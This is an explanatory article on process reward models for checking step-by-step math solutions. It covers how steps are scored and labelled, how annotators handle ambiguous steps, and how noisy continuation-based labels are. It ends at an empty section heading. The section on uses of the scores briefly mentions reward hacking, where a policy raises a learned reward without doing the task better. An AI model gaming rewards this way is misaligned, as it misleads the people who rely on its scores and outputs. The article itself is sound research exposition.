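# Process Reward Models: Judging Ambiguous Reasoning Steps in the Context of Earlier Steps

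## How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a step-by-step solution and scores each step. The score is usually an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Researchers build PRMs mainly to check the output of language models, which do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can run to dozens of steps, and an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

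An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and its developers train it on whether the final answer is right. The training labels are easy to produce, because a short program can compare each answer with the answer key, but they are slightly inaccurate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the answer check counts those as correct. Training a PRM avoids this problem, but a person or an automated method must judge the individual steps.

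The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and here each step counts as an action. Layout mostly determines where one step ends and the next begins. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines, so a step may contain a full calculation or only part of a thought. The prefix is the problem plus every step up to and including the one being judged.

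### One sentence in two solutions

Take the problem "Find all real x with x² = 5x". Here is a correct solution, version A:

1. x = 0 works, because both sides are then 0.
2. Now suppose x is not 0.
3. Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5.
4. The solutions are 0 and 5.

And here is version B, which is wrong:

1. Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5.
2. The only solution is 5.

The sentence about dividing is identical in both versions. In version A it is valid because step 1 has already dealt with the case x = 0 and step 2 has set it aside. In version B nothing rules out x = 0, so dividing by x loses that solution. A grader who saw only this sentence would have to give it the same mark in both versions and would be wrong in one of them, which is why a PRM takes the prefix as its input.

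*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a division of this kind among the example solutions from its own system. The problem asks for an odd number t between 0 and 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The policy divided both sides by t, "as long as t is not a multiple of 23". The range in the problem guarantees that condition, so the division is sound. But the policy had factored an expression incorrectly in the line before, and it went on to reach the wrong answer, t = 1. The PRM identified the factoring line as the mistake. Here too, a reader could not have told from the division sentence alone whether its result was true.

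### From the prefix to a probability

Write q for the problem and s₁, s₂, … for the steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the score of step t in its standard form as

rₜ = σ( f(q, s₁, …, sₜ) )

where f is a language model that developers have adapted to output a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

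The adaptation can take several forms. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with two small layers that produce a score, read at the last token of each step (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary network and trained it to predict a label as the next token after each step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, inserted a special marker after each step and computed two numbers there, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", which they converted into probabilities that add up to 1. One pass over the solution gives all the scores. In the usual left-to-right language model, the score of step 3 can depend on steps 1 to 3 but not on later steps.

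Training needs solutions with a label yₜ on each step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −[ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

In version A the division is labeled 1, so a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 (using natural logarithms) and a score of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60. In version B the label is 0, so a score of 0.95 is a confident mistake and gives a loss of 3.0. Suppose a PRM has learned to score the division sentence without using the steps before it. If 55% of the training solutions that contain the sentence use it validly, the PRM minimizes its average loss by giving the sentence a score of exactly 0.55 in every solution. A middling score can therefore come from a step that is hard to judge or from a model that doesn't use the prefix.

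An ORM can use the same loss, with a single label for the whole solution. It can also produce a number after every step, as a PRM does, so the difference between the two lies in their labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both kinds of model to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. They labelled every step for the ORM by whether the final answer was correct, and each step for the PRM by whether the steps up to that point were correct.

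Most labelling schemes do not assess steps individually after the first error. Uesato and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, then counted that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues (2023) supplied no labels beyond the first incorrect step. The last line of version B would therefore get a 0 under the 2022 scheme and no label under the 2023 one. Gadetsky and colleagues also label only the position of the first error, arguing that it is unclear what makes a step correct once an earlier one has gone wrong.

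Some researchers use the name "PRM" for a model that estimates the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from a given point in the solution. They get its labels by having a model continue the solution from that point many times. Zhang and colleagues call this a value model and reserve "PRM" for a model that judges the step already written.

### From step scores to a solution score

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into a single number. The two common ways are to multiply them and to take the lowest. As an invented example, suppose a PRM gives the four steps of version A the scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.90. The product is about 0.447 and the minimum is 0.55.

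If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the solution contains no error. The probability that the first error occurs at a particular step is the product of all the earlier steps' scores, multiplied by one minus that step's score. Gadetsky and colleagues use this formula in training.

| Step of version A | Score | Probability that the first error is here |
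|---|---|---|
| 1. x = 0 works | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 2. Suppose x is not 0 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 3. Divide by x | 0.55 | 0.406 |
| 4. The solutions are 0 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
| No error anywhere | | 0.447 |

Version A is correct throughout, but its overall score is below one half, mostly because the division scores only 0.55. If the same PRM ignores context, it will also give the division in version B 0.55. Suppose the last line of version B also scores 0.90. The product for version B is then 0.495, so the wrong solution scores higher than the right one. Using the minimum does not separate them, since both solutions score 0.55. Version A has the lower product because its first two steps each reduce the product by 5%, even though those steps make the division legitimate. A PRM that used them properly might give the division 0.95 in version A and 0.05 in version B, for products of 0.77 and 0.045.

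Multiplying step scores penalizes any long solution, however good it is. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged a slight bias against longer solutions but used the product anyway, because it did marginally better in their main test (78.2% of problems solved, against 77.6% with the minimum). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, likewise found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues point out that the lowest step score limits a solution's rank under either the product or the minimum. They recommend both methods for scores that estimate whether a step is correct. For scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, they found that the last step's score worked better, since the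 estimates overlap and multiplying them makes little sense.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy generates N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores each one, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. An ORM can also be used this way.

Step-by-step search uses the scores before a solution is finished. In the beam search described in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), the policy generates several first steps, the verifier keeps the highest-scoring fraction, and the policy generates several continuations of each step kept. This selection and continuation repeat until the solutions end.

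Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the policy so that high-scoring steps become more likely. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) rewarded the policy after every step, whereas training with an ORM rewards it only at the end of the solution. Using a PRM this way risks reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a check on the final answer is hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, but a PRM is a learned model with biases that a policy can exploit.

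### The first comparisons with outcome reward models

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published the year before. Human annotators checked 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. At test time, the policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores determined the answer.

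The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and on 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with a right answer, 4.4% contained at least one wrong step with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. One can't conclude much from that gap, because both figures depended heavily on the raters. They fell to 0.6% and 0.5% when an error counted only if both raters agreed, and rose to 8.3% and 6.5% when one rater was enough. Both reward models did much better than a plain majority vote, which got 22.3% of answers wrong and left wrong steps in 11.4% of the right-answer solutions.

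One explanation for the near-tie is that training the ORM on final answers had produced something close to a step checker. In the same data, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that in school arithmetic it is easier for a model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally, and they warned against expecting the same elsewhere. They also had so few step labels that they started the PRM's training from the finished ORM, so the two models are less independent than the comparison suggests.

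Training the policy itself produced a clearer difference. A policy trained only on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a policy trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of those from the final-answer policy contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of those from the imitation policy.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their policy and reward models were all based on GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. They built and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark each step positive, negative or, if it was ambiguous, neutral.

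Labellers mostly saw convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM scored highly even though they ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so human labels were likely to be informative. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

For the main test, the policy generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out from training. The solution the PRM scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM did clearly better than both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM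 and 61.3% for majority voting.

However, the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, and the ORM on about ten times as many as the PRM. To make the comparison fair, the team ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM to supply the labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size.

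The best-known efficiency figure also comes from this smaller experiment. Lightman and colleagues estimated that training on mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen ones. They used a simulated labeller and never ran the comparison with people. They also tried retraining the model that selected the solutions as they went along, but the process became unstable and brought no gain.

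Step labels clearly outperformed outcome labels in 2023 but barely did so in 2022, a difference Lightman and colleagues attribute to the amount of supervision. In their smaller experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the situation Uesato and colleagues were in. Step labels pulled ahead as the amount of both grew.

The absolute scores are now out of date. On the same 500 MATH problems, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports scores between 98.2% and 99.2% for the leading models, too close together to rank, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) lists GSM8K among the benchmarks that no longer distinguish strong models. The advantage of step scores also depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues reproduced it in mathematics, but when they trained and tested ordinary PRMs and ORMs across 14 fields, including law and health,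 the two performed about equally well. They attribute this to noisy step labels, which in those fields came from another language model, and to errors that accumulate as solutions get longer.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a large benefit from using step rewards in reinforcement learning for one very small model on GSM8K. The model got 63.7% of answers right after training on step rewards, compared with 53.8% after training on final answers. The study didn't use a PRM. A program checked whether each step's calculation matched one in the reference solution, so the result doesn't show how well a learned judge would do. On a sample of 45 questions, the model trained on step rewards wrote logically well-formed reasoning in 22% of its solutions, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. The step-reward model's solutions were long and tended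 to contradict themselves even where the individual calculations were correct.

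## What makes a step ambiguous, and how human labels treat it

A step is ambiguous if competent judges cannot tell from its text alone whether it is correct or useful, or if they disagree about it. Reading the earlier steps resolves some of these cases. In others, the judges have all the information they need but disagree about the standard, such as how much a solution may leave unsaid or whether a true but pointless remark counts as a good step. More context can't resolve those disagreements, so they require a labeling rule, and the main datasets use different ones.

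### Sources of ambiguity

Many steps rest on an assumption that the writer leaves out. If the line "Now suppose x is not 0" is deleted from version A of the solution to x² = 5x, the remaining text notes that 0 works, divides by x and gives the solutions as 0 and 5. The answer is right, and most readers would assume that the writer divided only in the case where x is not 0. A strict marker could still object that the text never excludes x = 0 before dividing. Whether the labeller gives the division a 1 or a 0, the label does not record that the step needs a condition that one short line would supply.

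Projects differ in how much they require a solution to spell out. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded competition proofs and gave no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the proof had justified Y and applied it properly. The labellers of PRM800K asked whether they could confirm a step in about 30 seconds, and had instructions to reject a step that required pencil and paper, even if it was correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe in words how strict an automated checker should be about harmless ambiguities.

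A step can also be true and achieve nothing. After step 1 of version A, the policy might write "The equation can also be written 5x = x²", which brings the solution no closer. Sometimes a step is useless only because of what came before it. The full instructions for PRM800K include the problem of finding the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000. Listing 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is useful at first because it reveals a pattern in the last digits. If the list goes on too long, the writer is stalling, and labellers were supposed to start downgrading the lines somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, using their own judgment. With only two labels, a stalling line has to get the same mark as either the insight that solves the problem or a false statement.

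To see what an earlier mistake does to later steps, consider a version C with an arithmetic slip:

1. x = 0 works, because both sides are then 0.
2. Now suppose x is not 0.
3. Divide both sides by x, giving x = 6.
4. The solutions are 0 and 6.
5. Because 0 is a solution, the product of the solutions is 0.

Step 4 follows from the steps before it, but it is false. It is a carried-forward error, meaning a locally valid step that rests on an earlier mistake. Labeling it 0 ignores the valid inference, while labeling it 1 marks a false conclusion as correct. Step 5 also comes after the mistake, but it depends only on step 1 and is true.

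In Version B, labellers may instead disagree about which step contains the error. One might blame the division, since x could be 0. Another might accept the division as true for every nonzero solution and blame the last line, which claims that 5 is the only solution. Suppose a PRM scores the division 0.05. Its loss on that step is 0.05 if the labeller blamed the division and 3.0 if the labeller blamed the last line. The training data include only the chosen location, with no sign that another was plausible.

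The PRM800K instructions include a similar solution to x² + x = 0, which divides by x "if x is not 0" and then answers x = −1. Labellers were to accept the division, or at worst call it neutral, and to reject the answer because it leaves out x = 0. The stated condition makes this judgement easy, but Version B has no such condition, so the example doesn't settle how to label it. The mistake in both solutions is an omission, so it isn't obvious which step to mark as wrong.

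The same doubt arises in the remainder problem that Lightman and colleagues published, where the policy wrote that an expression looked simpler as a difference of two multiples of t, then factored it incorrectly. Lightman and colleagues call this justification strange and note that their PRM did not flag it. A labeller who thought the confusion began there would put the first error one step earlier. Their quality checks allowed for some such cases, since researchers marked which steps in each test question could reasonably be called incorrect. New labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 questions.

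Some disputes depend on where one step ends and the next begins. If the policy had written version B as a single line, "Divide both sides by x, so the only solution is 5", both labellers would have marked that line wrong. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to put each step on a new line. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to split text into sentences. *AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that breaks a problem into subquestions, and the user sets how finely with a number from 0 to 1. At 1 it uses every subquestion, and at 0 it writes the solution in one go.

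Even a short step can contain several claims. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from a game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers: "For example, 3\*8, 4\*6, 12+12, etc." The paper's software, which tracks the approaches in a long solution, treats this step as three separate proposals. If one were wrong, a single label of 0 on the step would not show which.

### The neutral label in PRM800K

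Lightman and colleagues define their neutral label in two ways. In the main text, they use it for ambiguous steps, which might be subtly misleading or might be poor suggestions that are technically valid. Including the label let them put off deciding how to treat such steps. In the appendix that summarises the labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step has all of those properties and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

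Steps can get different labels under these definitions. "The equation can also be written 5x = x²" is unambiguous, but it is neutral under the appendix's definition because it makes no progress. A misleading step is neutral under the main text's definition, but a labeller following the appendix could call it unreasonable and mark it negative. Under the appendix's definition, a correct step is also negative if it contains a calculation that is hard to check, so a negative label does not always mean that the step is false.

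Since the labellers worked from the instructions, the neutral labels in the dataset probably record a lack of progress more often than doubt. The full instructions also gave labellers a separate "unsure" option to use sparingly for steps the rules didn't cover.

The early phase of data collection, which supplied about 5% of the labels, showed why progress needed its own label. Labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. For the remaining data, the team generated whole solutions in advance.

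The trained PRM predicts a probability for each of the three labels. To turn these into one score, a developer has to decide whether the neutral probability counts towards "correct" or "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues tried both in their main test, with each of the two ways of scoring a whole solution, and solved these shares of the problems:

| Treatment of neutral | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
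|---|---|---|
| Counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as positive gave a better result when the step scores were multiplied and a slightly worse one when the lowest step score was used. Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor and counted neutral as positive in the rest of their work.

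The treatment of neutral steps can change a solution's score considerably without changing which solution is selected. Suppose a PRM gives the step "Now suppose x is not 0" a probability of 0.50 for positive, 0.45 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The step scores 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.50 if it counts as negative. If the other steps of version A score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the product for the solution drops from 0.77 to 0.41. But if the competing solution is version B, with a product of 0.045, best-of-N selects version A either way.

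Even when a change in how neutral steps are treated puts a different solution on top, the test result stays the same if both solutions have right answers or both have wrong ones. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, that can easily happen. The treatment of neutral steps matters more when someone uses the step scores directly, as rewards in training or to point a reader to a doubtful line.

### Labels after the first error

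Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for not labeling steps after the first incorrect one. The first is that it keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple. When a solution is correct, both kinds of supervision provide the same information, that every step is right. When it is wrong, both reveal that it contains a mistake, and step labels also show where the mistake is. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. The second reason is that it keeps the amount of labeling work similar, because a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

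In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) share Gadetsky and colleagues' more basic doubt, because later steps inherit an earlier step's error.

Annotation software can make stopping at the first error the default. Potato's guide *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software marks every earlier step correct. This is quick, but it also marks any useless or doubtful step before the error as correct.

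Researchers who do assign a status to the later steps follow several conventions. Applied to version C, where step 3 contains the slip, they give these results:

| Convention | Step 3: x = 6 | Step 4: solutions are 0 and 6 | Step 5: product is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (Lightman and colleagues) | Negative | No label | No label |
| Count all later steps as wrong (Uesato and colleagues) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
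| Leave later inferences undefined (Jacovi and colleagues) | Incorrect | Undefined | Undefined |
| Count a step as wrong if it derives from a mistake (Pandit and colleagues) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Label the prefix (Jia and colleagues) | Contains an error | Contains an error | Contains an error |
| Give credit for carried-forward errors | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |

The last row is a familiar practice in school examinations, where a pupil who works correctly from a wrong intermediate result loses marks only once. Pandit and colleagues explicitly reject it and follow mathematics competitions, where the entire solution must be correct to earn full marks. Their rule also requires annotators to work out what each later step depends on, which a blanket rule does not. The annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps incorrect, but that total does not separate new mistakes from inherited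 ones.

Jacovi and colleagues studied answers to general-knowledge questions, which mix facts with inferences, and they treat the two kinds of error differently. In their example, a model must say whether California or Texas has more people. It gives Texas's population as 39.53 million, which is wrong, and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. This conclusion counts as logically correct because the annotators who judge the logic assume that all stated facts are true. Other annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. The two labels together record that the reasoning was sound but the information was false, which a single label could not do. After an invalid inference, however, the correctness of later inferences is undefined.

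Jia and colleagues avoid undefined labels by having each label record whether the prefix contains an error anywhere, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Version C then gets the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Adding steps cannot remove an error from a prefix, so the labels never return to 0, and the first 1 marks the first error. Uesato and colleagues' scheme produces the same pattern with 0 and 1 swapped, but here the label at step 5 doesn't imply that the step itself is wrong. The drawback is that every step after the first error gets a 1, whether it is the valid inference in step 4, the true statement in step 5 or a new blunder. A step that corrected the earlier error would also get a 1. Jia and colleagues set such self-correction aside in their main treatment.

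These differences matter when developers train a PRM on one dataset and test it on another. A model that has learned to give credit for carried-forward errors would score step 4 highly. Pandit and colleagues' rule would count that as a missed mistake, even if the model had identified the slip in step 3.

### Where annotators disagreed or could not decide

Jacovi and colleagues collected five annotations for each answer and kept the individual labels, along with each annotator's written reasons. Agreement was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. If no three annotators agreed on a step's label, the whole answer went into a separate set of borderline cases, which held 18% of the answers.

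The team then read the low-agreement steps, 199 factual and 52 logical, and assigned each one or more likely causes. For the logical steps, the most common cause was a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify (42%), followed by an unclear reference (31%). An invalid inference in an earlier step was a factor in 15 steps (29%). Jacovi and colleagues suggest that some annotators found it hard to separate the current step's inference from the invalid one before it. Under their formal rule, the logic of such a step is undefined, but the questionnaire had no option for that, so annotators had to call the inference correct or incorrect.

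An earlier invalid inference played a part in only one of the 199 factual disagreements. This is unsurprising, since annotators can compare a claim with a Wikipedia paragraph without following the argument around it. The most common cause of these disagreements was world knowledge that some annotators took for granted and others did not (26%), such as the fact that a civil war takes place within one country. The second most common cause was the boundaries between labels (24%), especially between "partially" supported and unsupported. So adding a middle category, as PRM800K did with "neutral", also adds a boundary for people to disagree about.

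These percentages come from the team's own reading of the disagreements. There is no matching count for steps on which the annotators agreed, so the percentages don't show how much an earlier error raises the chance of a dispute. Jacovi and colleagues also left the borderline answers out of their tests of automatic verifiers because those answers have no settled label, so the reported scores cover only the clearer cases.

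Li and colleagues let their annotators answer that they could not decide. Four researchers in natural language processing judged 422 cards, with one person judging each card. Each card showed a step that an automatic method had flagged, along with the steps around it, and the annotator judged whether the step was a particular kind of failure, such as needless repetition. The steps came from solutions by Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 game.

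Whether a restatement counts as repetition is partly a matter of taste. In a follow-up, one annotator looked at 45 steps that restated earlier content and called 21 of them repetition. These were 16 of the 25 steps that restated the model's own results, but only 5 of the 20 that restated information given in the puzzle.

Most of the undecided answers concerned abandonment, or whether the model had given up on an approach that could still have worked. Annotators could not tell from the text on 11 of the cards that asked about this, about one in eight. They left at most four answers undecided on all the other questions combined. If they had been limited to yes or no, they would have had to guess on those 11 cards, and training would have treated those guesses the same as confident answers.

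These puzzles have definite answers, so a program can compute whether a solution is still reachable from a given point. Li and colleagues showed the annotators the program's result for each of the 11 cards, together with the chain of earlier results that led to the abandoned approach. The annotators then settled 9 of the 11, matching the program's result on 7. Because they saw both at once, the experiment doesn't show how many cards the chain alone would have settled.

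## Labels estimated by continuing the solution, and their uncertainty

For most mathematics problems, unlike small logic puzzles, a program can't compute whether a solution is still within reach. Developers can instead have a language model continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. A label based on that count is a continuation label. Researchers also call it a Monte Carlo estimate, the general term for a probability estimated by random sampling. The method needs an answer key but no annotators, so developers can label millions of steps with it.

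### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The best-known version comes from *Math-Shepherd*, in which Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step t, they cut the solution off after that step and give the prefix to a language model called the completer. The completer writes N continuations, each ending in a final answer. If K of those answers match the answer key, the step gets one of two labels:

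soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 if K is 0

They then repeat this for the other steps. Wang and colleagues used a completer with 7 billion parameters and N = 8, and labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience, since it then only had to predict one of two tokens after each step.

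Continuations cost less than annotators but still take a lot of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, largely avoid continuations by labeling a step according to how much it raises the model's probability of the right answer compared with several wrong ones. The model can compute this while generating very little text. On 10,000 examples, this method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than labeling by continuation. A correct step that brings the answer no closer gets a low label, so this method also measures progress more than correctness.

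### Chance of success and correctness

The soft label estimates the success rate v, the probability that this completer will reach the right answer from this prefix. Because v depends on the difficulty of the rest of the problem and the completer's ability as well as on the step itself, it can be high after a wrong step or low after a correct one.

In version C of the solution to x² = 5x, step 3 divides by x and gets x = 6. Suppose the completer checks this result in six of eight continuations, finds 36 on one side and 30 on the other, and corrects the 6 to a 5. The soft label is then 0.75, although the step is false. By contrast, a correct step in a competition problem may come before a difficult passage. If only one continuation in eight gets through that passage, the correct step's soft label is 0.125. A PRM that learned these two labels would score the false step higher than the correct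 one.

| Step | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the completer often repairs it | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct, before a hard passage | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The same correct step, with worse luck | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label in the first row is a false positive, meaning a wrong step labeled correct. The one in the last row is a false negative. False negatives like this aren't rare, because all eight continuations fail about 34% of the time if the true success rate is 0.125.

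Increasing N makes false negatives less common but false positives more common. The chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − v)^N. For a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten, this is 34% with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell as N increased beyond 4, which they attributed to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels, but PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

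The 86% figure was measured on school arithmetic, using a completer that had already trained on the questions. When the team removed the questions behind the 160 steps from the completer's training data, the labels became markedly worse.

### Sampling error

Even as an estimate of the success rate, a label from eight continuations is rough. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

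√( v(1 − v) / N )

For a step with a true success rate of 0.5 and N = 8 continuations, the standard error is about 0.18. Such a step gets a soft label of 0.25 or less in roughly one labeling run in seven, and 0.75 or more equally often. Sixteen continuations reduce the standard error to 0.125, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 continuations.

More continuations don't remove the other problem. If the completer corrects x = 6 three times in four, the soft label approaches 0.75 as the number of continuations grows.

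### How the labels compare with human ones

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions once with continuations and once with a larger language model that judged each step directly. The human labels came from PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if a PRM both finds the errors and recognizes correct solutions as correct.

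| Source of the labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers with best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data. But the human-labeled solutions came from a different policy and different problems, so the cleanest comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in the labels.

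The order in the last column is almost the reverse. This is partly expected, because best-of-8 counts only final answers and a continuation label is a forecast of the final answer. All four PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

On GSM8K, the PRM trained on continuation labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. It found the first error in only 12% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and reported an error in 46% of the correct ones. Both failures are consistent with the worked cases, where the completer repairs some errors and often fails after correct steps when the problem is hard.

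False positives matter most in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues picked out such solutions from ProcessBench and tested two PRMs built on the same Qwen model. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

To study where continuation labels place the first error, Ding and colleagues had four models write eight continuations for every step in ProcessBench. They took the first step with no successful continuations as the predicted error. Predictions that came too early were mostly on problems the completer could seldom solve from the beginning. Predictions came too late when the completer could at first repair the real error and failed only after more errors had accumulated. With a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, the late predictions clustered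 on problems it usually solved, while with a Llama model they were spread more evenly.

The same step can therefore get a different label when the completer changes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues the solution. It compares hard labels from seven Qwen models with the human labels in PRM800K and reports agreement on 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, matched the human labels on 63% of steps, slightly less than those from two models with 1.5 billion. The small models specialize in mathematics and the large one does not, so size isn't the only difference. Still, a stronger completer doesn't guarantee better labels, perhaps because it corrects more mistakes as it continues the solution.

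### Keeping only labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered from a larger set of 3 million, reached an F1 of 73.5. It also beat majority voting in best-of-8, by 67.6% to 66.2%.

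Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the judge and the completers all came from the Qwen family and may make the same mistakes. Filtering probably also removes many solutions where readers could disagree about which step is the first error, such as version B, where one reader blames the division and another blames the last line. This leaves the PRM with clearer training cases but few ambiguous ones.

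Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, though the two had differed little before it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, and that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to tell the difference. They also tested how many of a step's eight continuations should have to succeed for the step to get a hard label of 1. Requiring only one worked best, and results got worse as the requirement rose.

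*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that lenient rule on a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, where a step was labeled 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded. Steps labeled 1 on the basis of very few successes behaved like mislabeled data in training. The team then chose solutions that contained both correct and incorrect steps and whose positive steps had high success rates. A PRM trained on the best 10% of solutions by this measure matched one trained on the full dataset.

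These findings are compatible. Steps with one or two successes include both correct steps on hard problems and wrong steps that the completer happened to repair. Labeling them all 0 penalizes the correct steps, and labeling them all 1 rewards the wrong ones. Using fewer of these steps reduces both errors, but it also gives the PRM fewer hard cases to train on.

### Correcting the labels

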